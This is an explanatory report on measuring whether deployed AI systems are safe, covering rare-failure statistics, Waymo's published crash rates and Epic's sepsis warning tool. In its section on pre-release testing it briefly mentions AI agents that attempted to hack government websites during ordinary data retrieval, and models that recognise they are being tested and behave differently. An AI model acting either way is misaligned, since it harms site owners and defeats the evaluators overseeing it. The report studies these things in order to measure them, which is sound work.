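# Measuring whether deployed AI systems behave safely after release

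## What counts as evidence that a released AI system is safe

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analyzing information about an AI system after its developer has put it into use. Other industries have long done something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across whole populations, and transport safety boards investigate crashes. Stein and Dunlop (2024) pointed to both as precedents for AI in *Safe beyond sale*. They observed that hundreds of millions of people were already using AI products, but information about how people used them and what harm resulted was largely missing.

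Released AI systems include driverless cars, warning tools in hospitals, chatbots, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. Most chatbots and agents run on a language model, a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and replies to whatever text it receives. Evidence about a system's safety comes either from tests before release or from real use afterwards, which engineers call production traffic. Nobody gets hurt in tests, but even careful tests leave much unknown about whether a system is safe.

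### Why tests before release leave the question open

The most obvious reason a test can miss failures is that it covers far fewer queries than real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and real use at billions of queries a day. If every query has the same chance p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, while a billion queries in real use produce about a thousand failures.

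Real queries also differ from test queries in kind. What a model can do depends on its context, the wording of the prompt and the tools connected to it. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. Rare behaviour can surface even in mundane work. *PosteriorBench* (2026) mentions AI agents that attempted to hack government websites during ordinary data retrieval.

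Users change, too. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes one of its software faults, which appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice before they could type that fast, so the fault did not appear until they had gained experience. Drift is change in a system's performance as its users, inputs or components change. AI systems can cause their own drift, because people adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*).

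A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the randomness was switched off and it replied once to each. When the randomness was on and it replied 10,000 times to each, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

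These counts come from a grader, an AI model that labels replies as harmful or not, and its errors could inflate them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws per request it would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests, even if every reply were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the actual error rate is well below that, so most of the effect is probably real. Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a test result for one wording is a poor guide to the result for another.

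Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) cites several studies of it.

Better statistics can narrow some of these gaps. Jones and colleagues sample each test query many times, estimate the probability that it elicits the bad behaviour, and extrapolate the trend among the ten worst queries to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. (Across their forecasts of the single worst query, the method was too low 34% of the time, and that is the dangerous direction.)

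*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses types of failure that nobody has seen yet. It builds on an old problem from ecology, which is to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a new species, based on the animals met so far. The algorithm keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure, and a developer can stop testing once the bound drops below a chosen threshold.

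Both methods require knowing what real use will look like. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the two, but only if the difference is known and the pattern of real use is fixed. Both assumptions fail if users change their habits after release, so somebody has to check how the system behaves once they do.

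### Outcomes, proxies and processes

An outcome measure is a count or rate of harm that occurred, such as injuries per million miles. A proxy measure is something easier to observe that stands in for harm, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that break a content rule. A process measure records what an organisation did about safety, such as the audits it held and the monitoring plans it filed.

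People care about outcomes, but for some harms the developer cannot see them. Psychological harm from chatbots is the clearest case. It may build up over many conversations, it depends on the user's circumstances, and the company's logs contain text but no diagnoses. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts eight model behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence, and asking the user to stay because the model needs company. The paper selects behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, which is weaker evidence than a measured link, and states that a single detection is not evidence that anyone suffered.

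A proxy's value depends on that pathway. If a company trains its model to stop claiming consciousness, the proxy falls at once, but it takes a study that follows users to show whether they are any better off. Published measures rarely track such outcomes. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of adherence to AI ethics principles from 257 articles. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (a measure could fall into more than one category). Many had no clear connection to the place where people experience harm, and many lacked guidance on what level should prompt action. Nearly half of the measures concerned fairness, so the tally describes AI ethics research more than safety monitoring, but it still shows a clear lean towards whatever is easiest to measure.

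Process measures are the least direct measures of harm, but they are the quickest to collect because they record simple facts, such as whether an audit took place by a given date. Their link to outcomes varies with the setting. Stein and Dunlop note that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it. A filed plan shows that someone has committed to look for problems, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that looking for problems has led to fixes in the past.

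### What a safety rate needs

Suppose a company announces that 40 users came to harm through its chatbot last year. To judge that number, a reader needs to know what the company counted as harm, how much people used the chatbot, how many such people would have come to harm anyway, and how many cases the company missed.

How an evaluation defines the event it measures can alone determine its conclusion. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared false alarms between racial groups and called the tool discriminatory. Its developer used the same data to argue that the tool was fair, because a given score meant the same risk in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues complain that many safety researchers still assume they will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

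Exposure, the denominator of a harm rate, is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, measured in units such as miles, conversations or patient stays. The choice of unit matters. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on long conversations from earlier research, the flagged behaviours persisted from one turn to the next far more often than expected by chance. Ten flagged replies may therefore come from one bad conversation, and a count per reply would treat them as ten separate events. For a harm that builds up over weeks, the natural unit is the user. The rate can also be hard to calculate because the company knows how many conversations took place, but families and doctors are often the ones who find out about the harm.

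The baseline is the rate of harm without the system, or with its predecessor. Evaluators usually divide the system's rate of harm by the baseline, so a result of 0.5 means half as much harm per unit of exposure. A fair baseline comes from similar people in similar conditions. People who turn to a chatbot when they are in distress would have more crises than average even without it, so the general population is a poor baseline for them.

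A count of zero is weak evidence of safety if the search was unlikely to detect harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, says that any claim that a drug caused no serious harm should be checked for how thorough the methods of detection were, and for how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents answer and report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but much less follows if only 10% answer and report none.

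With a grader, the chance of detection has a name and a number. Recall is the share of true cases that the grader flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are true cases. Prevalence, the share of conversations in which the behaviour really occurs, then follows from the share of conversations flagged:

prevalence = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

Akpinar and colleagues' best detector had an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76 on human-labelled replies. At those values, 1,000 flags would correspond to about 1,130 true cases, including those it missed. But the labelled replies were synthetic, and on the outside conversations the team checked only what the detectors had flagged, which measures precision but not recall. To measure recall, a person has to read unflagged conversations to find missed cases, which is slow when the behaviour is rare. Without recall, prevalence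 cannot be estimated from the flags.

### The arithmetic of rare events

We call a measure readable once there is enough data to tell acceptable from unacceptable safety at a stated level of confidence. Measuring rare failures takes a lot of data, and the amount needed is easy to calculate.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures have been seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same equation, it takes about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate p.

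The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that a dangerous system can operate for a long time without a known accident. Schäbe and Braband estimate, on admittedly rough assumptions, that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first known overdose in June 1985. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of 6 overdoses per 100,000 treatments. By early 1987 the machines had given about 100,000 treatments, with six overdoses, so the observed rate was about equal to that bound.

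The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug monitoring, notes that regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in a trial, which can make them seem more common than they are. The same guidance advises against the alternative of calculating a frequency from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in.

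Once failures appear, the count has a margin of error on both sides. As a percentage of the count, the margin shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the count. The table gives standard 95% intervals for independent events.

| Failures counted | Range for the true expected number | Range as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 3% to 560% |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 48% to 184% |
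| 100 | 81 to 122 | 81% to 122% |
| 1,000 | 939 to 1,064 | 94% to 106% |

Each failure also increases the number of trials needed to support a given claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of learned control programs, reports that certifying a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. Showing that a system improves on a known baseline likewise takes more data when the improvement is small. If the system halves the baseline rate, 6 events where 12 would be expected at the baseline rate are just enough to show at 95% confidence that it is better at all. If it cuts the rate by a tenth, the same claim takes about 250 events against an expected 280, which requires more than twenty times the exposure.

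All of this assumes that the team fixes n in advance. If it instead checks its dashboard every week and declares success the first time the bound falls below the target, it has many chances to succeed by luck, so its real confidence is below 95%. Li and colleagues designed their running bound to hold at all times simultaneously, so checking it repeatedly doesn't lower the confidence.

If a chatbot has a dangerous failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, then by the rule of three its developer must examine about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would take 300 weeks, or nearly six years, at 100,000 conversations a week, and three weeks at 10 million a week.

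Thirty million conversations is the best-case requirement. A system twice as safe as required, with one failure in 20 million conversations, would still produce 1.5 failures on average in 30 million, and it has only a 22% chance of producing none, as the simple bound requires. A grader with a recall of 0.76 raises the requirement to about 39 million conversations. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, the original 30 million would yield 30,000 false alarms, mixed with about three real failures if the system fails at the maximum allowed rate.

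Only machines can read conversations on that scale. Akpinar and colleagues use a classifier that needs little compute to select suspicious conversations for their grader. This cut calls to the grader by 97.1% on WildChat, a collection of human–chatbot conversations. The other way to get an answer sooner is to count something more common. Checking for a warning sign that appears once in 10,000 conversations requires only 30,000 of them, about two days' work at the slower pace. This is much of the reason to use proxies and near misses (unsafe events that could have caused reportable harm but did not), and it holds as long as the warning sign rises and falls with the harm.

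### When a new version arrives first

Developers now replace their models every few months. If 100,000 conversations are examined each week, a model in service for three months accumulates 1.3 million. Finding no failures in that sample would put an upper bound of about one in 430,000 on the failure rate, which is about 23 times the failure rate of interest. When the next model replaces it, the count restarts at zero unless the old model's record counts as some evidence about the new one.

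Engineers in older fields have argued for decades about when a record of past use counts as evidence of safety. Schäbe and Braband derive their conditions from the statistics. The old and new components must be similar and must work in similar environments, and the operator must have recorded all failures and all hours of use. They say that a component should usually be regarded as a different one after a bug fix. A change in environment can also make the record unreliable, even when the component stays the same. The European rocket Ariane 5 took over a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4, where it had worked for years, and its builders cut back on testing because of that record. The new rocket had a much greater horizontal acceleration, which made a number in the software too large to convert. The guidance computers crashed, and the first flight, in June 1996, failed.

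A less strict approach gives the old record some weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car with a clean record from autumn and winter that now faces spring and summer. An assessor may have good reason to believe that failure is no more likely in any given driving situation than before. The method combines this belief with the old record and any new driving data, which reduces the amount of new evidence required. Developers can also release in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work in which early deployment is small enough to contain the risk, and safe operation at each stage allows a tighter prediction for the next.

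The old version's record is evidence about the new version only if the new version is believed to be no worse. If an assessor is only 80% sure of that, a longer record of the old version does not make her any surer. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) adds that uncertainty about the effect of a change will often outweigh the value of the old data, and that experience with the new system accumulates too slowly to correct the estimate. For a chatbot, the old record still applies after a change to the billing page or the layout. Retraining the model, however, can alter its replies to any question, and by the standard of Schäbe and Braband a retrained model is a new component. Its predecessor's record can serve as a baseline for comparison but does not count as failure-free operation of the new model.

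### Four delays

Slow accumulation is the last of four delays before a measure can be interpreted. First, harm must appear, and dependence on a chatbot may take months of use to develop. Second, someone able to respond must detect the harm. The time from an unsafe action to its discovery is the detection lag, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that after release the true labels, the facts needed to check a system's output, may come late or never. Third, the person who noticed the harm must report it to somebody who keeps count. When Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024, only voluntary programmes collected AI incidents. Fourth, enough reports must accumulate for the arithmetic above.

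The first three delays postpone the answer and, while they last, make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a harm appears six weeks after the conversation that caused it, a doctor recognises it four weeks later, and the report takes another three weeks to reach the developer. Those thirteen weeks are the whole service life of a model that is replaced after three months. On the day of replacement, the developer can have reports only about conversations from the very start, and dividing those reports by all thirteen weeks of use gives a rate close to zero. The denominator should exclude conversations too recent for any harm they caused to have come to light.

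The remaining reports come in over the following three months, when the same users are already talking to the successor. Unless the developer has logged which version was used in each conversation, nobody can tell which of the two models caused the harm.

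## Waymo's crash rates per mile

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in American cities. Since September 2024 it has published the Safety Impact Data Hub, which compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo now updates the hub about every three months, and the latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. No other AI system in use has such a full public record of outcomes. Driving is well suited to such a record because crashes are visible, the harm is usually immediate, and cars record their mileage.

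### The miles needed to measure deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. The US traffic death rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

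At the same level of confidence, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and showing a modest improvement takes billions of miles. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, for example, they would have to drive about 7 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 75 deaths over that distance, and the cars' 60 would be just few enough to show an improvement at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars are safe before release by test driving alone.

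Measuring more common harms takes far less driving. At the rates Waymo now uses for human drivers in its cities, people average three injury crashes per 0.8 million miles, three airbag-deployment crashes per 1.9 million, and three crashes with a serious injury or death per 14 million. A fleet that had no crashes of one of these types over the corresponding distance would beat the human rate for that type.

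### How Waymo builds the comparison

The crash data come from reports that companies must file. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one such report, about a crash in Atlanta in December 2025. A car pulled out from a stop and hit the right side of a passing Waymo, and an ambulance took the Waymo's passengers to hospital "with unknown injuries".

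The first edition of the hub left out crashes whose severity was listed as "unknown". For the October 2024 edition, Waymo began reading the written accounts and counting every alleged injury, which moved four older crashes into the injury total, according to the hub's release notes (Waymo, 2025). In the notes, Waymo thanks two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for prompting some of that edition's changes. Outsiders can check how Waymo classified each crash because the hub links it to its federal report number.

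NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now need to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved no other vehicle, or began with the driverless car striking something. No database of human crashes uses these criteria, so Waymo dropped its comparison of minor property damage.

The mileage comes from Waymo alone, which publishes totals for each city and for map cells of about half a square mile. The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the same types of road, and excludes freeways.

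Waymo then weights the human crash rates by where its own cars drive. This raised the benchmarks by 18% to 29% when Waymo introduced it, because people hail taxis mostly in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent. Waymo also adjusts the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the true rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one (100/68). Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

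A driverless fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both have had a crash. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

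### Injuries first, serious injuries later

Waymo's cars had two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police in their first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). At the human crash rate that the hub later used, human drivers would have about five over the same distance. At that rate, two or fewer would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result was encouraging but inconclusive.

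The hub opened in September 2024 with comparisons for injury crashes and airbag-deployment crashes, and added serious-injury crashes in June 2025. It still has no separate figure for deaths. This is roughly the order expected from how often each outcome occurs, although the hub can't show whether injury or airbag-deployment crashes became measurable first, because it began with both.

The counts are now large for the two common outcomes, crashes with a reported injury and crashes with an airbag deployment. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82% (95% interval 79% to 85%). Airbags had deployed in about 80 Waymo crashes, compared with 437 for human drivers, also a reduction of 82% (95% interval 77% to 85%). These counts are derived from the percentages and numbers of crashes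 avoided that the hub publishes. The intervals here and in the table below treat the human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count.

The first results for serious-injury crashes came later, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. When Waymo announced the study, it called the 85% reduction in these crashes statistically significant but warned that it came from a small number of events. At the human crash rates in later editions of the hub, an 85% reduction means about two crashes where human drivers would have had about thirteen. The table adds the three latest editions.

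| Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Same distance, human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | about 2 | about 13 | 85% | 44% to 98% |
| 170.7 million (to December 2025) | 3 | 38 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| 220.6 million (to March 2026) | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The estimated reduction rose by ten percentage points between the first row and the last, but the bigger gain was in certainty. The lower end of the interval rose from below 50% at 56.7 million miles to 85% by June 2026.

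Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes stayed at three through the last 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. But the count may be incomplete, because Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, which it has to request. According to the two latest editions, if a report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as "unknown" for this category. The main page does not give the number of such cases, and recent crashes are the most likely to be missing. Even with five more serious-injury crashes, the reduction would be 86%.

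The largest share of the improvement, about 46%, comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against 404 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the reduction is only 48% (88 against 169), and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The hub does not record who was at fault, so its figures do not show how often a Waymo ran into someone rather than the reverse.

Waymo publishes these figures about twelve weeks after each quarter ends. Waymo (2026) announced the figures through December on March 19, those through March on June 24, and those through June on September 24. A crash on the first day of a quarter therefore enters the public rate almost six months later.

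### One city at a time: Atlanta

In the edition with data to December 2025, Waymo showed no rates for Atlanta because it had driven too few miles there for statistical significance. Three months later it had driven 5.4 million miles in the city, and Waymo (2026) reported that the result had become significant. Its cars had been in about 5 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 35, and 1 crash with an airbag deployment, where they would have had about 16. Differences this large can be statistically significant after only a few million miles.

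Waymo has not yet driven enough miles in Atlanta to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes there than human drivers. It had none, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. The hub shows this as a 100% reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. By the end of June, the human figure had grown to about 1.9 and that chance had fallen to 15%. To show at 95% confidence that it does better, Waymo would need about 14 million miles in the city without a serious-injury crash, which it could reach around the end of 2026 at its recent pace.

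### What is known about deaths

Waymo reports no separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, so at most three of the crashes in the table were fatal, leaving aside any cases marked "unknown". The hub counts crashes toward Waymo's rates regardless of fault. That includes crashes like one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into traffic waiting at a light and killed a person in another car. An empty Waymo was among the waiting vehicles that were hit.

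At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Whether Waymo's true number is zero, one or three, it is too close to three to show whether Waymo's rate is lower. If there has been one death, Waymo needs the 435 million miles calculated above, and would reach them in the spring of 2027 at 50 million miles a quarter. But the national rate is a rough guide at best, since it includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

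Waymo also cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but developers can run this kind of test before release, and it doesn't measure what happened on the road.

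The serious-injury result is probably the better guide. Waymo has 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers, so it could be as deadly only if its few severe crashes were far more lethal than theirs. The record contains no evidence of this, though three crashes are too few to rule it out.

### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in its cities, including those who are drunk, distracted or speeding. One could reasonably hold the cars to a higher standard. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, made this point to Axios about a Waymo that made a panic stop near a school at drop-off time. He argued that a careful and competent person would have slowed down earlier or taken another route.

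Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, and that the crash rate of sober or attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This is a reasonable but limited defense, and the size of the gap between Waymo's injury rate and the average supports it more strongly. Careful drivers would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's, and the hub's data can't show whether they have one.

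The adjustments to the benchmark are easier to test. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. If we also remove the weighting by district, using the 29% from 2024, the reduction is still about 66%.

San Francisco also has a large influence on the result. The human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers, with less than a third of the miles. In the other four cities together, the reduction is 73%. Waymo is well ahead of human drivers by all of these figures, but the figures vary more than the printed intervals suggest, and uncertainty about the benchmark is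 larger than uncertainty due to chance.

In its publicity in September 2026, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That number is the crash estimate for human drivers minus Waymo's count, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 510. Waymo acknowledges on the hub that it is hard to put an interval around that correction and that under-reporting may differ between cities. So 841 is a central estimate, and Waymo was wrong to present it as a minimum.

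Insurance claims can be used to compare Waymo with human drivers without relying on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, studied liability claims in collaboration with Waymo. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car, so newer vehicles do not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

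Claims are useful because someone outside the company decides whether to file one. But they don't show how Waymo would compare with sober, careful drivers. The evidence is also not independent, because Waymo took part in the research. Critics want more evaluations by people without ties to Waymo, according to Quartz's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report.

Outsiders can check Waymo's mileage less than any other part of its crash rates. California keeps its own records of driverless-car crashes, but those cannot be used to verify the miles driven. However, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers. Smaller errors could shift the percentages by a few points but would hardly change the conclusion.

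### New places and new software

Waymo's cars drive on streets that the company has mapped in advance, which limits where the result applies. It doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark covers the same counties and types of road. The hub compares only surface streets, because Waymo still has few freeway miles, and none of its five areas gets much snow. It also doesn't yet include Dallas or Houston, where Waymo opened its service to everyone during 2026. The similar results in five cities are some reason to expect the same elsewhere. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport institute, says in Waymo's June announcement that this consistency strengthens the conclusions.

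Another difficulty is that many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. Under Schäbe and Braband's strict standard, even a bug fix usually makes a new component, so no single version can be credited with the whole fleet's record. Waymo responds that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that research on older safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, often pools data even from different manufacturers. It judges each new version before release with separate tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

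Waymo now drives enough miles that the hub alone can give a partial answer to whether its good safety result depends on old versions. Subtracting the December 2025 edition from the June 2026 edition leaves about 100 million miles and 61 injury crashes, compared with roughly 358 expected of human drivers over the same distance. That 83% reduction is practically the same as the reduction over the whole record, so the good result does not depend on old versions. The subtraction is approximate because Atlanta's earlier miles were added between the two editions and Waymo revises its benchmarks.

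It is harder to notice that a new version is worse than the last one. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month and has about 11 injury crashes in that distance. If an update doubled that rate, the monthly count would rise to about 23, which would probably stand out within a month or two, though the public would have to wait for the next edition of the hub. Serious-injury crashes occur about once in 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the change would take more than three years to show at the present mileage, and Waymo would still look far safer than human drivers throughout.

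### School buses

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out, so that children can cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, someone filmed a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation that October, Axios reports. The Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software to solve the problem.

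In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall covering about 3,000 cars. A recall of driverless cars can consist of a formal notice to NHTSA and a software update, with no trip to a garage. The district continued to record violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, opened its own investigation.

None of this changed the crash rates, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the hub's counts. More miles would not have made the problem much easier to detect either. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, 19 passes would produce 0.02 injuries on average, too few to notice among the hub's 183 injury crashes. Yet after the Atlanta video, a spokesperson for Uber, whose app offers Waymo rides in that city, pointed to data showing that the cars are safer than human drivers.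 That may well be true of crashes, but it did not address the complaint about illegal passing.

Crash rates also miss the harm done by cars that get in the way. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday.pages.dev), an article about the 170-million-mile update, describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. If a patient dies because of such a delay, no crash report will mention the car. The hub also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo helped cause them. This keeps the comparison with human drivers fair, because police records don't count such vehicles for them either, but it leaves out that harm.

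A count of illegal passes is a proxy measure, and in Austin it gave a warning within one school term. It does not show whether Waymo was worse than human drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally. To compare them, the district would need to know how often Waymo vehicles and human drivers each encounter a stopped bus. Cameras on the buses could count illegal passes by both, and Waymo could use its driving logs to count its own encounters.

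## A sepsis warning tool in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss many cases. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which offers a tool called the Epic Sepsis Model that is meant to warn doctors sooner. The model reads each patient's electronic record every 15 to 20 minutes and calculates a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts the staff.

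The tool can harm patients by missing cases that staff trust it to catch, or by sending so many false alarms that staff ignore them all. Both problems are harder to measure than crashes, which stay on record whatever anyone does afterwards. A sepsis alert is a prediction, and the doctors who receive it try to prevent the predicted sepsis.

### Three years in use before a thorough test

Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals.

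Researchers usually measure how well such a score ranks patients by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect tool has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

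Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The tool sent alerts in 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity, or recall). Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18%. The tool's positive predictive value, or precision, was 12%, so an alert raised a patient's estimated risk from about 7% to 12%. An alert had an obvious chance to help in only 183 cases, about one for every 38 patients flagged, in which the patient had sepsis and doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

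Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

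A hospital of Michigan's size could have collected enough data for this result in weeks rather than three years, if somebody had set up the comparison when the tool was switched on. Michigan recorded about 56 sepsis cases a week during the study. With 100 cases, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.05 either way, which is small enough to tell 0.63 from 0.76.

### Scoring only the predictions that could help

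A warning is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the same model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and varied when they stopped counting its scores. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor had begun to act.

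| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
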